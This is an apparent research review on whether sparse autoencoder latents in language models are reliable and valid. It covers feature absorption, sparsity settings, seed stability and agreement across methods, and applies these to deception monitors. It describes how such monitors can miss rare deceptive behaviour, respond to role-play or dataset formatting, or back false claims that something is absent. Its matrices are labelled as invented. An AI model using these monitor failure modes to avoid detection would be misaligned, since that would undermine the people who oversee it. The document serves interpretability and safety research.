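A spelling task provides known answers in a real model. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of single tokens. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the SAE latent that best tracked each probe. In one SAE, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of activations that are correct) and recall (the share of S-words that activate the latent). With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.81 would mean the latent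 missed about a third of the S-words.

The main latent missed the word "short", although the probe detected it and the model could spell it. A separate latent for "short" was active instead. Its cosine with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active and so contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. That effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before switching it off. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the letter information, as the "lion" latent did in the theoretical example.

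Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four planted features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another, as in the theoretical example.

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues look for words that the probe classifies correctly while every latent for the letter is inactive. They count such a case as absorption if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the spelling and a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. About one in nine random directions would meet the cosine condition in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so the measure relies mostly on the causal condition. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent is only weakly active, and it stops working after layer 17 because the model has by then moved the information to another token.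 They expect the measure to underestimate the true rate, but still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

Researchers still use the test. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a first letter if its F1 exceeds 0.4. A latent with perfect precision could meet that standard while missing almost three quarters of the words that start with the letter. Two latents could therefore both pass as "starts with S" and activate on hardly any of the same words.

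### Mixed features from the wrong sparsity

The sparsity setting can also distort latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, and most researchers treat it as a free choice between simplicity and accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that data with planted features has a correct L0. Their smallest example has five orthogonal features, with two active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. With an L0 of 1.8, even when training started from the correct solution, the latents for four of the features also picked up part of the fifth. That part was positive if the fifth feature tended to occur with the latent's own feature, and negative if it tended not to.

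Mixing feature directions improves reconstruction when an SAE has too few active latents. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with the correct directions had a mean squared error of 4.88 when restricted to an L0 of 5, while a trained SAE with mixed directions and the same restriction had 2.73. A team choosing between them by reconstruction would discard the correct dictionary. Too many active latents also cause problems. In a synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, raising the number of active latents from 20 to 50 cut a TopK SAE's recovery from 98.4% to 23.4%.

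Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the average absolute cosine between an SAE's decoder directions. In their planted data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and latents also predicted concepts best at around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the best one. On the first-letter task, latents were cleanest at a lower L0, 25 to 50 in early layers and 50 to 100 in later ones.

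Mixing can raise or lower agreement between SAEs. As with absorption, two SAEs with the same low L0 and the same training text may match closely and both be wrong. If the training texts differ, the correlations between features differ too, and the SAEs may disagree about a feature that the model represents in only one way.

### From planted features to large models

A test with planted features can refute a general rule with a single case. If a latent can match a feature at a cosine of almost 1 yet never activate when the feature is present, a high absolute cosine cannot be sufficient evidence for a monitor in any model. Researchers can also count false matches in planted data, which they cannot do in a language model.

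These rates, however, do not carry over to real models. TopK was by far the best design on planted data, but on Gemma it had no such advantage over its partly random versions, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute its earlier success to the simplicity of the planted data. Their planted features occurred independently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's were all at right angles, which is impossible in a real model with more features than dimensions. The audit's figures are even less stable. With the same degraded setting, recovery averaged 11% in one series of runs and was 18 of 22 features in the other. All these tests also assume that each feature is a single direction, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that language models represent some concepts as circles.

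The first-letter task avoids some of these problems because it uses a real model, and anyone can check whether "short" starts with S. For deception, researchers would first have to establish which texts are deceptive. Specific kinds of lie could also have their own latents that absorb the general feature. Lan and colleagues recommend checking a latent's recall and using interventions to verify that its misses are not due to absorption. For a deception monitor, this means collecting lies on which the latent does not activate and testing whether other latents carry the information in those cases.

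## Training the same method again

A psychologist can test a questionnaire's reliability by giving it to the same people twice. The nearest equivalent for an SAE is to train it again on the same activations, with the same settings but a different seed. If a latent from the first run has no close match in the second, its existence depended partly on the seed.

This is an easy test to pass, because almost nothing changes between the runs. In most of the experiments described here, even the order of the training text stayed the same. It also tests the training method rather than a finished monitor, because the encoder of an SAE with frozen weights always gives the same activation for the same input. Variation between seeds matters when someone uses a latent to draw conclusions about the model, or applies results from one dictionary to another.

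### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. To compare two runs, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

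A cosine of 0.7 is well above the chance levels calculated in the previous section, but it is a loose standard for sameness. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and factor analysts would not call it even fair similarity. Matching at this threshold also isn't transitive, since a latent can match one in a second run, which matches one in a third, while the first and third are at right angles. In Pythia, at least, the cosines fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so the exact cut-off mattered less.

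Adding more runs turned up counterparts for more latents, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in an average run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given an explanation of this latent could predict where it was active with 87% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10.

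Both headline figures come from TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more, even at the same level of sparsity, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK SAEs may overlap less because TopK is discontinuous. A tiny change in the input can push a latent out of the top k and switch it off, which may create more separate solutions where training can get stuck.

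### An average similarity, and the case for consistency

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different measure. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average absolute cosine between the decoder directions of two dictionaries, under the best one-to-one pairing p:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × maxₚ Σᵢ |dᵢ · d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎|

Here n is the number of latents and all directions have length one. Despite its name, the measure does not use the latents' activations.

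They first tested SAEs on data with 16 planted features in 8 dimensions. The directions learned by a TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. But in 8 dimensions, the closest of 16 random directions to any given direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68, or somewhat less if the pairing must be one-to-one, so the ReLU SAE may have recovered almost nothing.

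When the dictionary had the right size, agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery of the true features. But with 160 latents for 80 features, SAEs matched the true features at 0.95 on average and each other at only 0.77. The spare latents can differ between runs, and they count towards the second average but not the first, so two runs can disagree even though both have found the true features. With too few latents (80 for 800 features), the two averages were 0.75 and 0.60.

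TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached a PW-MCC of 0.80 on Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues had chosen the training settings that gave the highest score, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable result than to a typical one. Common latents were much more consistent than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for those active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens. A latent for an unusual kind of deception would probably be in the rarer group.

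Song and colleagues want researchers to report such scores routinely. If latents change between training runs, other groups cannot replicate findings about them, and researchers have to interpret a new set each time. Using particular latents to steer a model or remove knowledge from it also assumes that those latents are well defined.

Paulo and Belrose instead conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Postal districts are similarly useful for delivering letters, even though someone could have drawn them differently. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is enough for exploratory work, but argue that safety claims need a measured level of stability. I would make that requirement depend on the claim.

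A latent that detects lies in held-out tests is useful even if no other training run produces it. But if another run produces different latents that work just as well, that undermines any argument that a dictionary lists everything the model represents.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With only a few seeds, researchers cannot distinguish a latent that recurs half the time from one that recurs almost always. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one anchor run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. The share of runs with a match estimates the latent's probability of reappearing in a new run.

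The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They report 52% stable and 10% unstable latents in one comparison, and 45% and 8% in another with the same stated settings. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

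To see what the unstable latents contribute, the researchers removed some latents of each kind from the reconstruction and measured the damage. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. Automatic explanations of the two groups also differed: "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones.

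Most unstable latents in this SAE therefore seem to be minor. But the removal test averages over ordinary web text, so a latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour would also appear to contribute almost nothing.

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The SAEs trained on it had very few stable latents, although their automatic explanations could still score well. So recurrence across seeds distinguished the trained model from the random one where explanation scores did not. This is good evidence that stable latents reflect something GPT-2 has learned, though it doesn't establish that each one corresponds to a single feature.

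### Subspaces that recur when single latents do not

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of many ways to describe something that every run finds. For example, if the model uses several directions within one plane, one run may place its latents along some directions in that plane and the next run along others. Both runs then find the same plane, even though no latent recurs. Factor analysts call this problem rotation.

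Gerasimov and colleagues tested for this by finding the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents, then checking how well these directions accounted for the unstable latents of another run. The directions did almost as well as the second run's own. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked about as well on other runs.

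But the shared region is large. The unstable latents spread over an effective 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of an average direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The close match between the two runs' main directions is better evidence than the overlap alone.

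A synthetic model shows that the proposed mechanism can cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane, with 8 active at a time. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the runs agreed on the plane far better than chance. The researchers partly recovered the 20 features by clustering what the SAEs had failed to reconstruct. The plane therefore had a correct list of features that the SAEs missed. The researchers do not claim that all instability in real models has this cause.

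If many latents lie in a small shared subspace, some could also pass the 0.7 rule by accident. In a plane, a quarter of all directions would count as a match for any given latent. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for such false matches in Pythia-70m by comparing activations. Stable latents and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest directions. This counts against accidental matches among stable latents, but a shared subspace could still explain why other latents are unstable.

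The correlation of 0.90 is also the closest thing here to a psychologist's retest reliability, and it equals Nunnally's threshold for interpreting small differences. But it applies only to latents that had already passed a similarity test. Similar directions do not guarantee similar activations, since Nelson and colleagues proved that two encoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents. A correlation also depends mostly on strong activations, so it can be high even if two latents differ on many weak ones.

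Lim, Dasari and colleagues found that they could predict a latent's stability from a single run, which is useful because training more runs takes a lot of compute. Latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A classifier using six such statistics ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

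### Why the headline figures cannot be compared

The share of matched latents and the average cosine can rank the same dictionaries in opposite orders. If half the pairs in one comparison have a cosine of 0.95 and half have 0.3, the average is 0.63 and 50% pass the 0.7 threshold. If every pair in another comparison has a cosine of 0.69, the average is higher but none pass.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on the vision model DINOv2. They took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts recur and half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every latent recurred at a cosine of 0.5, so the average alone can't establish their interpretation.

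| | Model and dictionary size | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Average absolute decoder cosine of pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7, as a share of 95 other runs | 0.75 on average |
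| Lim, Dasari and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 latents | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% of latents |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | Average decoder cosine of pairs | About 0.5 |

Whether a latent counts as stable also depends on the number of runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues count a latent as stable if it reappears in both of two other runs. A latent with a 90% chance of reappearing in any one run has an 81% chance of meeting that standard, but only a 3% chance of reappearing in at least 95% of 95 runs. Whether the pairing is one-to-one matters little, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches either way.

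The studies also differ in the models, the location in the network, the length of training and the number of active latents. In the Pythia-70m experiments, the share of latents that were stable fell from 64% with 64 active latents per token to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. At 256, more than two thirds of the latents were never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

These differences may help explain a conflict over SAE designs. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse. Song and colleagues tuned each design for consistency, and their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that lowered the average. They also attribute the 30% figure to standard SAEs, although it came from TopK, the design they favour. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sensibly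 reports three measures for the same SAEs: the average best cosine, the share of pairs above 0.7, and the share that also agree by encoder.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Training a larger SAE changes the instrument, so it is no longer a simple retest. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary lacked that information, but if the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had it and the combined SAE has counted it twice.

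Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 was active on the phrase "make sure", where the smaller SAE's reconstruction was particularly poor. Leask and colleagues set the cut-off for a close counterpart at a cosine similarity of 0.7, because latents whose closest match fell below about that value tended to improve the smaller SAE when added to it. They used 0.4 for a pair of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so the 0.7 cut-off does not apply to every model.

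Larger dictionaries also combine features. A small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with three latents for colours and three for shapes, using two at a time. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people and Germany. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size that suits the task.

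The effect of dictionary size on agreement between seeds is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent effect when they increased the size from 16,384 to 65,536. The unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### Building stability into the training

Some designs are more stable because they restrict what the SAE can learn. Archetypal SAEs require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of data points, with positive weights. Fel and colleagues report that this makes training runs much more alike, and that a slightly relaxed version reconstructs activations on images as well as ordinary SAEs do. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get the method to reconstruct activations competitively on text. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*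 instead puts the latents in a fixed order and trains the first ones to reconstruct the activation without the later ones.

More stable SAEs can also reconstruct activations less accurately. In GPT-2, ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. But a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, explained as much variance as one of the TopK SAEs with a third as many unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a stable dictionary by pooling latents from many runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

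TopK SAEs also become more stable when fewer latents are active. In GPT-2, the stable share rose from 50% to 62% as the number of active latents fell from 80 to 32. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed with planted features that too few active latents can make an SAE mix features together. A team that chose its settings for stability alone could therefore end up with latents that recur reliably but mix features in this way.

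*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that addresses this sort of shared error. The name stands for cross-sample consistency regularization, meaning consistency between inputs to one SAE, not between seeds. Suppose a general feature is present with strength 1 in 100 inputs, and a specific feature is also present with strength 1 in 4 of them. An ordinary sparsity penalty adds up the activations, so it is 104 for two separate latents but falls to 96 + 4√2 = 101.7 if the specific latent absorbs the general feature in those 4 inputs. C²R instead takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations and adds the roots. This gives 10 + 2 = 12 for separate latents and rises to √96 + √8 = 12.6 with absorption. C²R then multiplies by the squared cosine between the latents' directions, so latents at right angles are not penalized.

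On Gemma-2-2B, this reduced absorption without harming reconstruction. Jin and colleagues trained with five seeds to estimate the uncertainty in their benchmark scores, which is different from checking whether the same latents recur, so their evidence concerns the quality of the latents more than their reliability.

Stability that comes from a constraint is not by itself evidence about the model. In the extreme case, two runs with the same seed and data agree perfectly, and the second adds no information. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting point.

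One control is to check whether latents recur just as often in a randomised model under the same constraint. Another is to test the constrained SAE against known answers, as Fel and colleagues did using known classification directions and artificial mixtures of images. Their SAEs did well on these tests, which is better evidence for the SAEs than stability alone.

### What agreement between runs can support

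The correction for attenuation implies that a score with a reliability of 0.5 cannot correlate above √0.5, or 0.71, with its construct. A similar limit applies to directions. If two latents have a cosine of r with each other, their average cosine with any true feature direction cannot exceed

√((1 + r)/2)

because that is half the length of the two directions added together. For r = 0.7 the limit is 0.92, and for r = 0.3 it is 0.81. There is no corresponding lower limit. Two latents can be identical and both be at right angles to the feature they are supposed to capture. Retest agreement therefore caps validity but does not establish it.

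The cap applies to the claim that both latents capture one particular feature. It does not limit how well a single frozen latent can detect lies, which a developer can test directly. If the developer retrains the SAE, those test results do not automatically apply to the new dictionary, even if it contains a latent with the same name and a cosine above 0.7. The developer needs to test the new latent and set a new alarm threshold for it.

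Instability is more damaging when a developer argues that something is absent, for example that a model has no representation of some dangerous plan because the dictionary has no latent for it. If such a latent appears in only 5% of runs, a single run will usually miss it, and 20 runs will all miss it 36% of the time. Training more seeds reduces this risk, but it cannot reveal a feature that never gets its own latent under that method.

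## Comparing different methods on one model

A method that works differently from an SAE may find features that the SAE misses with every seed. Agreement between different methods is also stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, because different methods are less likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack a deception feature. An SAE yields a plausible "deception" latent 80% of the time if the feature exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Finding such a latent raises the probability that the feature exists from 50% to 80%. If training the SAE with a second seed almost always repeats the first result, right or wrong, finding the latent again leaves the probability at about 80%. If a different method with the same error rates but independent errors also finds the feature, the probability rises to about 94%.

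Real pairs of methods fall somewhere in between, because they always have something in common:

| Methods compared | What they share besides the model |
|---|---|
| Two seeds of one SAE | The training text, the objective and all the settings |
| A TopK SAE and a ReLU SAE | The activations, the reconstruction objective and the pressure towards sparsity |
| An SAE and a transcoder for the same MLP | The pressure towards sparsity and usually the training text |
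| A probe and a difference of means | The labelled examples |
| A probe and an SAE latent chosen by its name | The activations |

Two SAE variants trained on the same activations are nearly the same method. Both try to rebuild the same vectors from a few directions, so both can lower their loss by letting a "lion" latent absorb "starts with L". *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 by how well their latents predicted concepts. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes and found that latents with similar directions usually had similar activations too. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, similarity in direction explained 87% of the variation in similarity of activations.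 Suvorikova and colleagues proved that these two similarities can diverge completely, so we should not expect the same relationship when comparing an SAE with a different kind of method.

### A matrix for deception and role-play

A monitor for deception could easily react to fiction instead. A model playing a pirate generates many false statements without deceiving anyone. A team could check for this by building the kind of matrix that Campbell and Fiske proposed, with two concepts (deception and fiction) and three methods.

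The team needs an SAE latent, a probe and a difference-of-means direction for deception, and one of each for role-play. It scores the same texts with all six and correlates the scores. Since a latent is zero on most tokens, its score for a text could be its highest activation in that text. To measure each method's reliability, the team repeats it with a new seed or a new sample of training examples.

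The numbers below are invented. D stands for deception and R for role-play. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between different methods for the same concept are in italics.

| | D, SAE | R, SAE | D, probe | R, probe | D, means | R, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, SAE | (0.73) | | | | | |
| R, SAE | 0.22 | (0.73) | | | | |
| D, probe | *0.72* | 0.14 | (0.90) | | | |
| R, probe | 0.14 | *0.72* | 0.25 | (0.90) | | |
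| D, means | *0.67* | 0.13 | *0.76* | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| R, means | 0.13 | *0.67* | 0.15 | *0.76* | 0.23 | (0.80) |

This pattern passes because every italic value is at least 0.67 and no deception score correlates above 0.25 with a role-play score. The method has a small effect, since the deception and role-play probes correlate at 0.25, while a deception probe and a role-play difference of means correlate at 0.15.

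Now suppose the team had written all its positive examples by giving the model a persona, such as a dishonest salesman for deception or a pirate for role-play, and had used ordinary requests as negative examples. The matrix might then look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | D, SAE | R, SAE | D, probe | R, probe | D, means | R, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, SAE | (0.67) | | | | | |
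| R, SAE | 0.47 | (0.67) | | | | |
| D, probe | *0.15* | 0.03 | (0.89) | | | |
| R, probe | 0.03 | *0.15* | 0.82 | (0.89) | | |
| D, means | *0.15* | 0.03 | *0.79* | 0.72 | (0.89) | |
| R, means | 0.03 | *0.15* | 0.72 | *0.79* | 0.82 | (0.89) |

The deception probe and the deception difference of means now correlate at 0.79, slightly more than in the matrix that passed. But the deception probe correlates more strongly with the role-play probe, at 0.82, and almost as strongly with the role-play difference of means. All four directions mostly detect persona instructions. The SAE latents, which were not trained on these examples, correlate only weakly with the four directions. A team that compared only its two deception directions would have preferred this failing case to the one that passed.

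Kantamneni and colleagues found a real example of this problem in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE latent told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The latent was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and the AI texts in this dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. When the researchers ran a logistic regression probe trained on the same dataset over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation, so the two methods agreed because both had picked up on the dataset's formatting.

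Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features includes a matrix that compares two SAE seeds, probing and an analysis of the model's weights. Five of the six comparisons contain only a question mark. *Case Study* rates the sixth, the overlap between the two seeds, as low to moderate. The matrix covers only one concept, so even a complete version would test convergent validity but not discriminant validity. According to *Case Study*, researchers rarely check whether a "deception" latent stays silent on sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals. Only two of the nine cells in its table of interventions have entries, for the effects of removing or amplifying a latent on the behaviour it is named after.

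The page's claim that no comparisons across methods exist is too strong. Several studies have compared SAE latents with other methods on the same model, but most tested which method performs better.

### Equal performance without agreement

Two detectors that each classify 90% of texts correctly may make exactly the same errors, or they may disagree on as many as 20% of the texts. The correlation between their scores can also mislead, because it depends on the proportion of deceptive texts in the test set. Suppose two detectors each have an AUC of 0.94 and have nothing in common except that both give higher scores to deceptive texts. If the scores within each class are normally distributed with equal spread, the detectors correlate at 0.55 when half the texts are deceptive, but at 0.05 when only 1% are. Researchers should therefore also calculate the correlation separately for deceptive and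 honest texts, which in this example is zero for both.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents improve on ordinary probes, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these SAE probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers that used the activations directly. They then picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, with and without SAE probes among the options. SAE probes were chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered average test performance. They did not help when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse than the other methods when the test texts differed from the training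 texts.

This is a fair test of usefulness, but it is weak evidence about whether the methods have found the same feature or different ones. The selection step compares class means, as the difference-of-means method does, but for latents instead of entries of the activation vector. An SAE probe chosen this way depends on the same labelled examples as its competitors. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects latents by the same rule. It takes them from a transcoder for Qwen models and from an SAE for others, but calls both "SAE probes". To get an independent SAE column in its matrix, a team would have to choose latents by name, or with other examples, before looking at the examples used for the probe.

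One of the 113 tasks gives better evidence about whether two methods have found the same feature. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to detect bad grammar but was often active on sentences labelled as grammatical. Many of those sentences were in fact ungrammatical. A logistic regression probe also flagged such sentences, so the two methods shared some disagreements with the labels, which neither could have copied from the labels themselves. The researchers then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the original labels. Against the corrected labels, the latent and the probe were about equally accurate overall, but the latent did considerably better on the sentences that had been mislabelled, probably because the probe had learned some of the errors in its training labels.

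### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods detect a concept in text and steer a model to write about it. The concepts came from automatic labels of SAE latents, with 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. The detection tests also included deliberately confusing texts, such as ones that used a related word in another sense. For steering, the researchers added each method's direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, following the request and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

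| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's internals, detected concepts almost as well as the best methods. Two methods could therefore both score above 0.9 because the generated texts have a distinctive vocabulary. Their scores would not show that they had found the same internal representation, or even that such a representation exists.

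The difference of means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar split for deception. Some simple mathematics may explain why. If activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier points along

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two class means. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. The noise in each entry has variance 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the classifier's direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second entry cancels noise in the first. The classifier is the better detector. Adding its direction to an activation, however, also lowers the second entry, which has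 nothing to do with the concept.

The same reasoning applies to an SAE latent. Its encoder direction corresponds most naturally to a probe, and its decoder direction to a difference of means. A low cosine similarity between a probe and a decoder direction is therefore weak evidence that they represent different features.

The two SAE rows differ in how the latent was chosen. Using labelled examples to pick it raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings.

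Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, pursued this explanation. They relabelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by topic. For each forum, they looked for latents that were active in posts with a given tag and quiet in others, kept those with a clear effect on the model's output, and used the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. In Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model in AxBench, where SAE latents had scored 0.14 to 0.19.

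In their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen did not repeat AxBench under equal conditions. They selected the latents with the best evidence and used simpler concepts, on which prompting also improved. But their results show that a low score for "SAEs" may reflect a wrong label, while a suitable latent exists elsewhere in the dictionary. The results also provide some evidence of convergence. When they dropped the filter for effects on the output, steering got only modestly worse. Latents chosen only because they tracked human tags still pushed the model towards those topics. This agreement is more informative than the ranking because the tags and the steering test have little method in common.

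Whether two methods agree on steering can also depend on the steering strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a latent in Qwen3-1.7B associated with disclaimers. As the researchers increased the strength from low values, the model gave disclaimers more often and then less often, and at a high setting it spoke like a contemplative philosopher.

### Variables that researchers specify in advance

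Mueller and colleagues compared SAE latents with distributed alignment search on variables from explicit causal models. In one set of tasks, the model completes prompts about a city's continent, country or language, such as "Paris is on the continent of". The researchers replace part of the activation vector with values from another text. If that part holds the continent, the swap should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answers about country and language. Half the prompts test for the intended change and half test that the other answers stay the same, so the benchmark also checks discriminant validity.

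Alignment search learns its own directions for the swap. For the other methods, the researchers trained a mask that selects which units to swap: SAE latents, principal components or single entries of the activation vector. These are the percentages of correct outcomes for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers:

| What the researchers swap | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from alignment search | 75 | 57 | 62 |
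| Single entries of the vector | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| SAE latents | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| Principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 |
| The whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 |

Alignment search did best, as expected, since it was the only method that trained its directions on this task. SAE latents did no better than single entries of the vector, even though SAEs were developed because such entries are thought to be poor units.

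The check on other attributes is very important because a method can get a perfect score without isolating the variable. When the researchers looked for the variable that holds the answer in a multiple-choice science quiz, swapping the whole vector succeeded 100% of the time in the best layer.

The table still does not show whether alignment search and the SAE found the same representation of "continent", because the two could succeed on different cities. A more direct test would swap the SAE latents first and then the alignment directions. If the first swap already transfers everything the alignment directions carry about the continent, the second should have no further effect. Also running the test in the opposite order would show whether one representation contains the other.

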